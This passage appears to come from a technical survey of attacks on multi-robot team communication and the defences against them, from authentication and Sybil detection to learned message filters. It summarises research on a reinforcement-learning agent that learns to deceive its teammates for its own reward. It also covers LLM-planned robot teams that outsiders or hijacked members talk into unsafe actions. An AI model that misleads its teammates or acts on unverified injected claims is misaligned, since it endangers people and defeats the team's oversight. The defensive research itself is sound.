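An attacker who can't intercept a team's messages may still be able to send new ones. Someone with a radio near the firefighting team could send a fire report under the name of a perception robot. They could also invent twenty robots and report the same fire from all of them, which is called a Sybil attack. In a replay attack, they would record a genuine report and send it again an hour later, when that fire is out and the action robot should be somewhere else.

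All of these attackers are outsiders without the team's keys. A compromised robot is a harder problem, because its name and keys are genuine.

### Parity bits

Wu and colleagues suggest a parity bit as a defence against their bit-flipping attack. This is one extra bit, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. The message 1011 has three ones, so its parity bit is 1 and the robot sends 10111. If the first bit flips on the way, the receiver gets 00111, counts three ones and discards the message. If the first two bits flip, the receiver gets 01111, counts four ones and accepts a false message.

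A parity bit detects errors from noise fairly well. Suppose a robot sends 16 bits plus a parity bit, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping. About 16% of messages then contain an error, and the parity bit detects about 93% of those.

A parity bit does very little against an attacker who can rewrite the message. To replace 1011 with 0011, the attacker counts two ones, sets the parity bit to 0 and sends 00110, which passes the check. Longer checksums catch more accidental errors but have the same weakness, because anyone can calculate them.

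### Message authentication

Message authentication replaces the parity bit with a tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate. With a key that two robots share, it works as follows:

1. Before the mission, an operator loads the same secret key into both robots.
2. The sender puts together its name, the content of the message, and a counter that goes up by one with every message.
3. It feeds all of this and the key into a mathematical function, which returns a tag of, say, 8 bytes. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different tag.
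4. It transmits the name, counter, content and tag, but never the key.
5. The receiver calculates the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, it discards the message.
6. If they match, the receiver checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted from this sender. If so, it accepts the message and stores the new counter.

An attacker without the key can only guess the 8-byte tag, and each guess has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

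The receiver checks the tag before it stores the counter. Otherwise, an attacker could send a forged message with a huge counter, and the receiver would then reject every genuine message that followed.

The counter stops a simple replay. If the receiver has accepted message 41 and an attacker resends message 12, the receiver rejects it because the counter is too low, even though the tag is valid. Lost packets cause no trouble, since the receiver can accept message 43 straight after message 41.

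However, a counter doesn't show how old a message is. Suppose an attacker jams message 42 at the receiver, records it elsewhere and delivers it a minute later, before the sender has sent message 43. The counter is still the highest so far, so the receiver accepts an outdated report. A timestamp covered by the same tag would reveal the delay if the robots' clocks agree. But a receiver that rejects everything older than half a second also discards genuine late messages, including the old but useful ones that Gao and colleagues' method tries to keep.

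Digital signatures do the same job with two keys. The sender signs each message with a private key it never shares, and the other robots check the signature with the matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so a robot can check its teammates' messages without being able to forge them.

### What authentication costs

An 8-byte tag and a 4-byte counter add 12 bytes to every message. A TarMAC message has 48 numbers, or 192 bytes at four bytes each, so it grows by only 6%. The 16-bit messages of Seraj and colleagues grow from 2 bytes to 14. Shortening the counter is risky because, at ten messages a second, a 2-byte counter runs out in less than two hours, and old messages then become valid again unless the robots change their key.

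The extra bytes also make short messages more fragile, because a single wrong bit makes the tag check fail. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, adding the counter and tag to a 16-bit message lowers its chance of arriving intact from 85% to 32%. Error-correcting codes can repair most flipped bits before the check, but they make the message even longer.

Authenticating a message usually adds little delay. On a radio that sends 250,000 bits a second, a 12-byte shared-key tag takes about 0.4 milliseconds to send, and a 64-byte signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes about 2 milliseconds. If ten robots share a channel and each sends one signed message every tenth of a second, the signatures alone fill a fifth of the available time. Signatures also require more computing than shared-key tags, which matters on very small robots.

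Managing the keys is often the hardest part. The simplest scheme gives the whole team one key, but then any robot can calculate a valid tag for any name, so an attacker who captures one robot can impersonate all of them. With a separate key for each pair, a team of ten needs 45 keys, and a message to everyone needs nine tags. At 8 bytes each, the tags take 72 bytes, more than one signature, so signatures suit teams that broadcast. If an attacker captures a robot, its teammates only have to stop accepting that robot's key, but somebody must first notice the capture and tell them.

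Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* that keys loaded in advance are impractical for ad hoc teams, where robots often join and leave. This objection is fair when the robots belong to different owners, but much weaker for a fire service that owns all its robots and can load the keys at the depot.

A team could let newcomers register their own keys on the spot, but then one attacker could register twenty. Signatures wouldn't reveal that the keys all belong to the same attacker, because they show only which key signed each message.

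Authentication doesn't help against jamming either, and an attacker with a stolen key can produce perfectly valid tags.

### Many names, one transmitter

Sybil attacks work because many multi-robot algorithms count or average their inputs. Suppose a drone that provides a radio link hovers at the average position of its users. If three real users stand at one spot and an attacker adds nine fake users 100 metres away, the drone hovers 75 metres from the real users.

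The attacker can put any name in a message but can't easily disguise where the signal comes from. A radio signal reaches the receiver both directly and after reflecting off walls, the ground and other objects, and the mix depends on the transmitter's position. Messages sent under two names from the same transmitter therefore arrive with nearly identical patterns, and the two patterns still match each other as the transmitter moves.

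Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, used this to detect Sybil attacks without distributing keys. Their algorithm runs on commercial Wi-Fi radios and detected more than 96% of spoofers in experiments with quadrotors that served small ground robots. Gil and colleagues also derived limits on how much a Sybil attack can disrupt a broad class of coverage tasks, in which robots spread out to serve an area. According to Huang and colleagues, who developed a competing system, the method needs two antennas and a robot that spins on the spot, which is demanding for a very small robot.

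ScatterID works with one antenna. It surrounds the antenna with four backscatter tags, small battery-free reflectors that can switch between reflecting and absorbing radio signals.

1. When a neighbour transmits, the reflectors take turns switching on and off. The difference between "on" and "off" gives the strength of each reflection.
2. The four strengths form a vector p. They depend on how far the neighbour is from each reflector and on how much power it uses.
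3. The robot divides the vector by its length, f = p / ‖p‖, which removes the effect of power. With two reflectors, for example, readings of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so an attacker can't pass for two robots by doubling the power.
4. The robot repeats this every 0.6 seconds. Ten readings make a profile of the neighbour's movement.
5. A statistical model compares the profiles of every two names. If they are too similar, the robot treats both names as fake.

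In tests with small wheeled robots, ScatterID detected 97.6% of fake robots and wrongly rejected 5.1% of genuine ones. The robots drove at 20 centimetres per second in a 4.5 by 5.5 metre office and on an 8 by 10 metre rooftop. ScatterID's model was trained on data from the same two places, so the results don't show how well it would work somewhere new.

Two attackers can make detection harder by sharing their fake names and swapping them at random, so that no name follows the path of a single robot. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* with two attackers, four fake names and two genuine robots. At every transmission, each attacker used two of the four names, so every fake name came from the same robot as one other, although the pairs kept changing.

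The new version of ScatterID therefore records how close each name is to its nearest match at each transmission, whichever name that is. Across all types of attack, it detected 96.1% of fake robots and rejected 5.7% of genuine ones. Its detection rate against the colluding attackers was about 54 percentage points higher than the 2019 version's, although the new version had never been trained on such attacks.

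The false alarms matter because a robot that runs ScatterID cuts its link to any neighbour it classifies as fake. If each of ten genuine neighbours has a 5.7% chance of rejection and the errors are independent, the robot cuts off at least one of them 44% of the time. In a firefighting team, that neighbour could be the only robot that sees the fire. Huang and colleagues also assume that genuine robots follow different paths. Two robots that drive close together, as in a convoy, might look like one transmitter with two names.

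### Certainty under stronger assumptions

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues, 2020) covers networks in which each node measures part of a changing process and exchanges estimates with its neighbours to reconstruct the rest. Mitra and colleagues point out that noise limits radio-based detection to probabilistic guarantees, and claim that their method can offer deterministic ones.

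The method relies on the nodes being of different types, such as different combinations of hardware and software. The attacker can take over any number of nodes, but only of one type. If a node has a neighbour that the designers have made immune to attack, it uses only that neighbour's estimate. Otherwise, it needs neighbours of at least three types. It sorts their estimates and discards them from the top until it reaches one from a different type, then does the same from the bottom.

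For example, suppose three red neighbours report 90, 85 and 80, two blue ones report 21 and 19, and a white one reports 20. Discarding from the top removes the three red estimates, and discarding from the bottom removes the blue 19. The node averages the remaining 21 and 20 to get 20.5, whereas a plain average of all six would be 52.5. Adding a hundred more red neighbours with false estimates would not change the result, so the method does not need an honest majority.

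Mitra and colleagues argue that this also stops Sybil attacks that copy an existing robot, because the copies carry the same digital signature as the original and so count as the same type. If the right mix of types or trusted nodes exists throughout the network, every honest node's error shrinks to zero over time, whatever the attacker sends.

The guarantee is purely theoretical and depends on strong assumptions, including that every node knows the true type of each neighbour, even the attackers. If nodes took the type from an unauthenticated message, an attacker could claim three types from one transmitter. A real team would therefore need an authenticated record of each robot's type, which brings back the key distribution that Gil and colleagues and the ScatterID group wanted to avoid. ScatterID needs no such record, although it makes mistakes.

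The proof also assumes a noise-free linear process, a fixed network and an attacker who never breaks into a second type. Moving robots would have to keep suitable neighbours in range at all times. Even in a fixed network, deciding how to distribute three types so that the condition holds is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

The method covers compromised robots as well as invented ones, because its calculation is the same whether or not a false estimate comes from a real machine. ScatterID can't detect a compromised robot that uses only its own name, because there is no second name to match with it.

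### A robot that learns to mislead its teammates

A team member can send harmful messages even if nobody has hacked it. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team and then replaced one member with an agent whose only goal was to maximise its own reward. They kept the other agents' networks fixed.

The self-interested agent n adjusts its network in the direction

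g = E[Σ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ], summed over all agents j.

πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given the team's observations z, and Aₙ is the advantage of the self-interested agent, meaning how much better than expected things went for it. The sum includes the other agents because its messages affect what they do. If a teammate's move happened to benefit the self-interested agent, training changes its messages to make that move more likely. This calculation runs through the teammates' networks, which makes the agent a white-box attacker during training.

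The agents worked in simulated grid worlds. In the two coverage tasks, six agents earned reward for entering unvisited cells, either anywhere on the map or only in its right half. In path planning, 16 agents earned reward for each step they spent at their own goals, and no two could occupy the same cell.

The table shows the average reward per cooperative agent, followed by the reward of the self-interested agent.

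| Task | Fully cooperative team | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6, 45.5 | 45.6, 103.7 | 60.8, 32.9 |
| Coverage, right half only | 52.9 | 47.5, 27.6 | 34.8, 90.9 | 50.8, 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0, 17.8 | 8.9, 37.7 | 27.1, 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's reward by 128%, 229% and 112%. Its teammates did worse than a fully cooperative team that exchanged no messages, which earned 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4. In the first coverage task, honest messages added only about four points to each agent's reward, while manipulative ones caused a loss of more than 20, so a team can lose much more by trusting its messages than it gains from having them.

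To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a sender's observation from its message. In the coverage tasks, this observation includes a map of the cells the sender has covered. The reconstructions were much less accurate for the self-interested agent than for the others. Its messages also distorted the other agents' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered, so it was misleading them and not just using a different code.

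The manipulation stopped working once the cooperative agents could train again with the self-interested agent in the team. They recovered nearly all their lost reward, and the self-interested agent ended up with less than it had earned when silent. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not train both sides at once, leaving that to future work. The recovery shows that a team can learn to resist one particular liar, but not that it could keep up with an attacker that changes its messages in response.

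Manipulation also depended on competition. When a physical barrier kept the agents from competing for the same cells, sending messages made no difference to the self-interested agent's reward. Members of a fire team with one shared reward have no reason to mislead one another. That could change if drones from several companies joined the same search and each company earned money for the survivors its own drones found.

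### Robot teams controlled by language models

In some newer teams, each robot uses a large language model as its planner and writes to its teammates in ordinary sentences. These messages get their meaning from human language instead of reinforcement learning, but a false message from a genuine teammate is just as hard to deal with. A robot may refuse an unsafe instruction from a stranger but accept the same content when a teammate sends it as a progress report.

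*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the ScatterID group) studied this in simulated teams of three to nine robots. The tasks were patrolling a warehouse with ground robots alone, patrolling one with ground robots and drones, working in a hospital without photographing protected areas, escorting hazardous cargo, and handing over items securely.

They compared two kinds of attacker. An attacker with outside entry can only speak or write to one exposed robot and has to get it to pass on an unsupported claim as team information. An attacker with privileged access controls one robot and sends messages in its name. Neither can change the language models, the networking software or the central planner.

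The teams used three architectures:

- **Direct messages:** the robots agree on their actions by writing to one another.
- **Plan first:** a central model proposes a plan, and the robots then discuss it among themselves.
- **Planner in the loop:** the robots report only to a central model, which revises the plan and assigns the tasks.

For each task, Huang and colleagues listed the possible unsafe actions, such as a particular robot leaving its patrol zone. The table shows the average share of these actions that occurred, calculated from the published results for all three language models. "Rules" are task-specific safety rules in the robots' instructions. For privileged access, the count excludes the attacker's own robot.

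| Architecture | Outside entry, with rules | Outside entry, no rules | Privileged access, with rules | Privileged access, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 62% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Plan first | 56% | 65% | 38% | 70% |
| Planner in the loop | 16% | 39% | 26% | 57% |

For the two designs with a central model, these averages are lower than the figures in the paper's abstract, 97.8% for plan first and 88.3% for planner in the loop. The abstract's figures match individual combinations of task and model, not averages.

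Keeping a central planner seems to help a great deal. Teams with one faced the same two tasks as teams with the plan-first design, so those two rows are directly comparable. The teams with direct messages worked on three other tasks, which may have been easier to attack. But a central planner is a single point that a jammer could cut off.

Much of the benefit against outsiders came from keeping their claims from spreading past the exposed robot. With safety rules in place, that robot passed on the outsider's claim and a teammate adopted it in 93% of attempts with direct messages, 46% with a plan first and 30% with a planner in the loop.

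Privileged attackers don't have to get past this point. With rules in place, they reached their full effect after about 22 interactions on average, compared with 39 for outsiders. But in the plan-first teams, outsiders caused more unsafe actions than privileged attackers. The gap was largest in the patrol with drones, where, in teams that ran on GPT-4o, an outsider triggered 6.2 of 9 possible violations and a privileged attacker triggered none. This may be because the exposed robot restated the outsider's claim in its own words, making it more convincing than the attacker's own message.

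The safety rules helped some models much more than others. Across all the tests with privileged access, they cut the average share of unsafe actions from 76% to 29% for GPT-4o, from 78% to 55% for Qwen3-235B, and from 84% to 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Huang and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 because commercial robot dogs use them or closely related models. All three models are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems.

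As a further defence, the researchers built a gate that checks each claim before another robot or the planner uses it. The gate looks for supporting evidence, such as a local inspection. If it can't verify a claim, it still delivers the message but attaches a warning that the message doesn't prove, for example, that an area is clear.

The gate reduced the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. The test covered only one model, Qwen3, with one task per architecture and three runs per setting. The gate worked best against outsiders in the plan-first team, where the rate fell from 87.5% to 37.5%, and worst against privileged attackers in the same team, where it fell only from 66.7% to 54.2%.

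It is less clear how well the gate distinguishes true claims from false ones. In the handover task with a privileged attacker, it marked all 63 messages it checked as unverified, so it acted as a general warning, which can make robots cautious about everything, including genuine reports. The published results for the gate include the number of violations but not how well the teams did their ordinary work. The attackers also did not adapt to the gate.

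Huang and colleagues conclude that robots should trust a claim based on its evidence rather than its sender. They recommend that each message state where its information came from, how recent it is and what supports it. This is practical when robots send messages in plain language or share observations. With learned messages, the receiving robot would need a trained network to judge whether a message fits what the robot sees.

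## Detecting bad messages and training against attackers

Authentication shows which robot sent a message, but not whether the message is true. To withstand a compromised robot, its teammates have to judge the content of each message or learn to act sensibly when some messages are false. Engineers can't write rules for judging learned messages, so researchers use statistical models and trained networks.

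### What false alarms cost

Suppose a team exchanges 10,000 messages and 1% of them are bad. A filter rejects 90% of the bad messages and 5% of the good ones. That is 90 bad messages and 495 good ones, so only about 15% of the rejected messages are bad.

The filter cuts the share of bad messages among the accepted ones from 1% to 0.1%, but it discards 5.5 good messages for every bad one. Filtering is worthwhile only if a bad message does more than 5.5 times as much harm as losing a good one. If 10% of the messages were bad, the same filter would discard only one good message for every two bad ones. A filter that helps during an attack can therefore hurt the team the rest of the time.

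The harm from lost messages depends on which ones the filter rejects. If it rejected 5% of a perception robot's fire reports at random, this would hardly affect the action robot, because the next report would arrive one step later. But filters tend to reject messages that look unusual, and the first report of a new fire is unusual. If the perception robot repeats the report and the filter rejects it every time for the same reason, nobody puts the fire out.

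### Comparing messages from nearby robots

Robots that are close together see overlapping parts of the world, so their messages should agree. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses this expected agreement to estimate the probability that a sender is truthful.

Each robot compresses its observation into a short code and sends the code's values with their uncertainty. The receiver also knows each sender's position relative to its own. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at different places vary together, predicts how similar two robots' codes should be given the distance and direction between them. The model learns this from honest observations alone, without labels or examples of attacks.

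The receiver then compares three explanations for each message:

- **Truth:** the code fits the other robots' codes, given where everyone is.
- **Plausible lie:** the code describes a scene that a robot could have met, but one unrelated to the sender's surroundings.
- **Implausible lie:** the code describes nothing that robots normally see.

Bayes' theorem turns these comparisons into a weight for sender j:

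c(j) = Σ P(h | messages, positions), summed over every combination of explanations h in which j is truthful.

The receiver multiplies j's message by c(j) before adding it to the others.

In a simplified example, each code is a single number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the codes of two neighbouring robots have a correlation of 0.9. One robot's own code is 1, and its neighbour sends −1. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination is about 3,500 times less likely if the neighbour is truthful than if its message is unrelated to its surroundings. If the initial probability of a lie was 1%, the probability that the neighbour is truthful is now 3%.

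If the two robots are so far apart that their codes are uncorrelated, the message is equally likely whether the sender is telling the truth or lying plausibly, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's honesty. This filter therefore can't catch a believable false report from the only robot that sees an area.

In the first experiment, six simulated drones each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide together whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows their accuracy when one drone sent bad messages. For comparison, it includes results for a simple filter that rejects messages with unusually large values.

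| Attacker | No filter | Size filter | Gaussian-process filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty robot with no goal | 74.2% | 71.4% | 74.6% |
| Unaware of any filter | 50.2% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Keeps its messages within the normal range | 54.9% | 56.3% | 73.5% |
| Adaptive, trained against the Gaussian-process filter | – | – | 63.5% |

The size filter stopped the crude attacker but was almost useless against one that kept its messages within the normal range. The Gaussian-process filter stopped both, because it also checks whether messages are consistent with one another. The adaptive attacker still did considerable damage.

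The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of liars. In a group of eight drones with two liars, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two and 57.8% when it allowed for only one. Allowing for three liars when there was only one lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so setting the limit too high is safer than setting it too low.

The second experiment used the coverage task from Blumenkamp and Prorok's study of self-interested agents. With six honest agents, the team covered 71.9% of the area in 58 steps without the filter and 70.4% with it. A manipulative agent that did not account for the filter reduced coverage to 44.5% without the filter and to 64.9% with it. Against an adaptive agent, the team with the filter covered 56.5%.

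Mitchell and colleagues also tried replacing the sum of the messages with their median, which ignores extreme values. The honest team's coverage fell to 50.9%, not much better than the 45.9% it achieved without communication. Along with false messages, the median removes an honest robot's report of something no other robot can see.

The researchers note that no filter can stop every attack without harming honest teams, because a capable attacker can make its messages arbitrarily similar to honest ones. They suggest judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it. By that measure, the filter reduced the worst loss of coverage from 37% to 21%.

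### Repairing suspicious messages

A team can try to restore the original of a suspicious message instead of ignoring it. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, built a filter from two networks, a detector and a reconstructor. The detector outputs the probability that a message is malicious. With that probability, the filter passes the message to the reconstructor, which estimates what the sender would normally have sent. The repaired message joins the others as usual.

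The labels come from the simulator, which tracks the compromised robot and its original message. The detector learns from these labels and from the team's reward. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original messages and to leave honest messages unchanged. False alarms should therefore do less harm than with a filter that discards messages. In the earlier example, most of the information in the 495 good messages might survive.

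In the experiments, the attacker controlled one robot, which moved normally but added a learned disturbance to its messages. The black-box attacker received more reward when the team received less, and was penalized for large changes to the messages.

The group tested the filter with three communication methods. In predator-prey with CommNet, the attack reduced the team's reward by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in another, and the filter brought the reward back close to normal. In an easy version of Traffic Junction with TarMAC, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and recovered to 96.4% with the filter. In two StarCraft battles with NDQ, a method that keeps messages short, the attack sharply reduced the win rate, and the filter raised it to around 60% and 55%.

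These recoveries were against an attacker that had stopped learning. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and trained the attacker again, the team's reward fell by around 30% in one predator-prey task and 20% in the other, and much of the original damage returned.

R-MACRL addresses this problem by training a group of attackers and a group of filters in rounds. In each round, a new attacker learns to beat the current mix of filters, and a new filter learns to withstand the current mix of attackers. The algorithm then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

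R-MACRL raised the expected reward by 2% to 11% over a single filter in the predator-prey and StarCraft tasks with one attacker. With two compromised robots in a StarCraft team of four, the gain was 2% in one battle and 8% in the other. These gains are small compared with the damage that the retrained attacker did to a single filter, so varied training only partly solves the problem.

### Reducing a message's weight in the decision

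In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) doubt that repairing messages is practical, because a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know. If an attacker replaces a report of a fire in the east with one of a fire in the west, the receiver can't work out from the new message where the real fire is. Xue and colleagues' attacker added only a limited disturbance, so part of the original information could survive.

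ADMAC, the system that Yu and colleagues built, doesn't try to recover the original. It limits how much a doubtful message can affect the receiver's action:

v = f_B(h) + Σ w(mⱼ) · f_M(o, mⱼ), summed over all senders j.

Here h is the robot's memory, o its observation and mⱼ the message from sender j. The network f_B scores each possible action based on the robot's own observations, and f_M scores each action based on one message. The reliability estimator, another network, takes h, o and mⱼ and outputs the weight w, between 0 and 1. A softmax turns the total scores v into probabilities.

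Suppose a robot's own observations give "north" a score of 1 and "south" a score of 0, while a message gives them 0 and 3. If the message has a weight of 1, the totals are 1 and 3, and the robot goes south with a probability of 88%. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.3, and the probability falls to 33%. But a message that gave "south" a score of 30 would bring the probability back to 88%, even at that weight. Low weights protect the robot only if a single message can't produce extreme scores. ADMAC keeps every number in a message between −1 and 1, which should help.

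The researchers collected about 300,000 examples to train the estimator, some with honest messages, some with random replacements and some with changes calculated by a white-box attacker. A message is labelled reliable if it gives an above-average score to the action the robot would most likely have chosen without an attack, whether or not anybody changed the message. An honest but unhelpful message can thus count as unreliable, and a harmless false one as reliable. This labelling suits a defence meant to protect decisions, but it assumes that the robot's normal choice is good.

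Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC with five agents in three tasks: collecting food, finding prey, and a treasure hunt in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs another agent to collect it. They used four attacks that were absent from training. One added random noise, one drew ten random messages and picked the most harmful, and two followed the gradients of the agents' networks, one in a single step and the other in five.

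The experiments measured how many steps teams needed to finish as attacks became more frequent. ADMAC had the best overall results, ahead of plain TarMAC, adversarial training and the ablated message ensemble of Sun and colleagues, which looks for agreement among subsets of messages. A hypothetical version of ADMAC with a perfect reliability estimator did better still, so misjudged messages account for much of the remaining damage.

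All four attacks were new to ADMAC, but none of the attackers learned over whole episodes how to get the estimator to rate their messages as reliable. An attacker could, for example, send accurate reports until the robot faced a decision where a false report would do serious harm. It is unclear how well ADMAC would handle that.

The ADMAC paper acknowledges that the method becomes less robust when messages are likely to carry unique information. A robot that has already searched a spot and found nothing can recognise a false report of a target there, but the firefighting team's blind action robots have very little to check a report against.

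### Training against a varied group of attackers

Adversarial training exposes the team to simulated attackers so that the action policy learns to cope with false messages, without judging each message individually. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it helped under strong attacks but slightly slowed the team when there was no attack. A team that trains against a single attacker may learn to resist only that attacker, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative agents may have done.

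Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, therefore used a population of attackers in a method called MA3C. Each attacker can disturb every link differently, so in a team of ten robots that exchange messages of 32 numbers, it has to choose 2,880 changes at every step (10 × 9 × 32). MA3C splits this work among ten cooperating networks, each of which takes one robot's observation and chooses the 288 changes to that robot's outgoing messages. Training an attacker requires no labels, because its reward is the negative of the team's reward. The size of the changes has a fixed limit.

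Training alternates between the team and the attackers:

1. In each episode, the team practises against an attacker drawn at random from the population, which has 20 members by default.
2. After a while, the algorithm picks a quarter of the attackers and trains them further against the current team.
3. It records how the team behaves under each new attacker, and another network condenses these recordings into a vector.
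4. If the vector is far enough from that of the most similar existing attacker, the new attacker joins the population and the oldest one leaves. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps whichever of the two similar attackers does more damage.

MA3C measures how varied its attackers are by comparing the team's behavior rather than the changes to the messages, because two very different changes can lead to the same mistake. In one StarCraft battle, one attacker sent two fighters to a false enemy position, and another made one fighter wander off and leave its partner to fight alone.

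The team meets the attackers at random, so it learns to do well on average. Failing completely against one of 20 attackers would lower its average by only a twentieth. R-MACRL is more cautious because its equilibrium is against an attacker that exploits the weakest point.

Yuan and colleagues tested MA3C on StarCraft, Traffic Junction, a gold-collecting task and Hallway, where agents in separate corridors must reach a target at the same time. The attackers were newly trained, and the team had not faced them in training. In one version of Hallway, a team with no special training never succeeded under attack. Training on random noise barely helped, and the success rate still fell by 87 percentage points. MA3C matched or beat the other methods overall, but it became less robust without the rule that keeps the attackers varied.

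Every method did worse when the attackers could make larger changes than in training, but MA3C still had the highest win rate in the StarCraft battle. Yuan and colleagues describe the test attackers as unseen, which is a weaker claim than calling them adaptive, because an adaptive attacker would have to train against the finished MA3C team.

Later comparisons rank these defences only partially. DMAC, Ma and colleagues' method of training a team while an adversary cuts its links, did much better than R-MACRL under a learned attack. MA3C and ADMAC each did better than the message ensemble in tests by their own developers. None of these studies compares the Gaussian-process filter, R-MACRL, ADMAC and MA3C on the same tasks with an adaptive attacker for each, so the strongest of the four is unknown.

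### Disrupting coordination in training

A compromised robot can also move in ways its teammates don't expect, and message filters don't protect against this. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train teams to keep working when teammates can't see or predict one another. Their method, IBAL, disturbs observations and actions instead of messages.

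IBAL repeatedly divides the team into two groups, G₁ and G₂, and uses mutual information to measure how strongly the second group's actions a₂ influence the first:

I(o₁′, a₁; a₂ | τ) = I(o₁′; a₂ | a₁, τ) + I(a₁; a₂ | τ).

Here τ is the team's history, a₁ is G₁'s action, and o₁′ is its next observation. The first term on the right is large when G₁ can see what G₂ is doing. The second is large when the two groups coordinate their actions.

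The simulated attacker reduces each term separately. It sets to zero the parts of G₁'s observations that reveal most about G₂. In a StarCraft team of eight, with one agent in G₁ and seven in G₂, it hides 35 values, or five per teammate. It also changes the agents' actions to disrupt their coordination. The team trains under both disturbances, with many different divisions into G₁ and G₂.

Lee and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward under a given attacker equals its expected reward in an ordinary Dec-POMDP with altered rules, so existing MARL algorithms can train the team without modification. They report that IBAL is more robust than earlier methods under a range of attacks, including when some teammates are missing.

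If robots share their observations by radio, hiding the values that describe a teammate is much like losing that teammate's messages. IBAL may therefore prepare a team for jamming better than random message dropout, because it removes the information that matters most for coordination. DMAC's training with missing messages also helped against false messages, but it is an open question whether IBAL does, since false messages mislead a robot and IBAL's zeros only withhold information.

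### Changing the message format

In October 2026, Song, Yao and colleagues proposed Herm, a system that replaces learned messages with hyperdimensional symbolic messages, in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*. These messages combine long random vectors, each of which stands for one concept, such as "enemy 2", "health" or "low".

Long random vectors rarely resemble one another. On a scale where identical vectors score 1, the typical similarity between two random vectors of d numbers is about 1/√d, which is 0.06 for 256 numbers and 0.18 for 32. Herm combines them with two operations. Binding (⊗) joins two vectors into one that resembles neither, so "health" ⊗ "low" means that health is low. Bundling adds several vectors into one that resembles all of them. A robot's description of its surroundings is then

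Σ identity ⊗ [Σ (attribute ⊗ value)],

where the inner sum covers the attributes of one object and the outer sum covers all the objects in the observation.

A receiver reads the health of enemy 2 by reversing the binding with "enemy 2" and "health" and finding the known value closest to the result. Each fact is spread over the whole vector, so random errors in individual numbers partly cancel. Similar values also have similar vectors. For example, a value 30% of the way from the minimum to the maximum takes the first 30% of its numbers from the maximum's vector and the rest from the minimum's. The encoding itself needs no training, labels or examples of attacks.

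The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the team succeeded with no attack, a one-step gradient attack and a five-step gradient attack, with both attacks at the strongest setting tested. CroMAC trains ordinary learned messages to withstand changes. MAIC is an older communication method, combined here with Sun and colleagues' message ensemble.

| Task | Herm | MAIC with message ensemble | CroMAC |
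|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5m_large | 67.2, 18.6, 33.9 | 48.9, 15.1, 36.0 | 16.3, 0.5, 1.6 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | 79.0, 25.1, 58.5 | 77.8, 6.2, 37.5 | 64.5, 0.8, 24.7 |
| Hallway, version 4 | 100, 92.7, 97.5 | 5.3, 0, 0 | 99.3, 0, 17.3 |

Herm was very robust in Hallway, where agents have little to report. In the StarCraft battles it usually did better than the other two, but the one-step attack still reduced its wins by about 70%. The message ensemble almost never completed Hallway, even without an attack. Song and colleagues explain that in such small teams every message is essential.

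The five-step attack did less harm than the one-step attack, which is surprising because more steps normally make an attack stronger. The limits on the two attacks may explain this. With φ as the typical largest value in a message, the one-step attack changes every number by 0.5φ. For a message of 256 numbers, that is a total distance of 8φ (0.5φ × √256). The five-step attack seems to limit the total distance to φ, so its changes would be at most an eighth as large. A five-step attack with the same limit as the one-step attack might do far more harm. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box attacker can easily calculate harmful changes to Herm's messages because a single network turns them into input for the robot's decision.

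The format also uses more bandwidth, since a vector of 256 numbers is more than five times as long as a TarMAC message. In simpler tasks, 128 numbers were enough for most conditions, but 256 worked significantly better in complex tasks. With only 32 numbers, the team did poorly even on a clean channel, because the concepts started to overlap.

Herm could also give a liar more influence. When a receiver combines descriptions of the surroundings, it gives more weight to those that differ from its own, because they are more likely to contain something new. A completely different description gets about 2.7 times the weight of an identical one. This helps when all the robots are honest, but the Gaussian-process filter does the opposite and treats nearby robots that disagree as less trustworthy.

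The attacks in these tests only disturbed honest messages. A compromised robot could instead send a correctly formatted message that gives the wrong position for the enemy. But unlike an ordinary learned message, this one can be decoded, so a receiver could compare the claimed position with its own map or with other robots' reports. Song and colleagues have not tested such a check.

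## Guarantees from voting over messages

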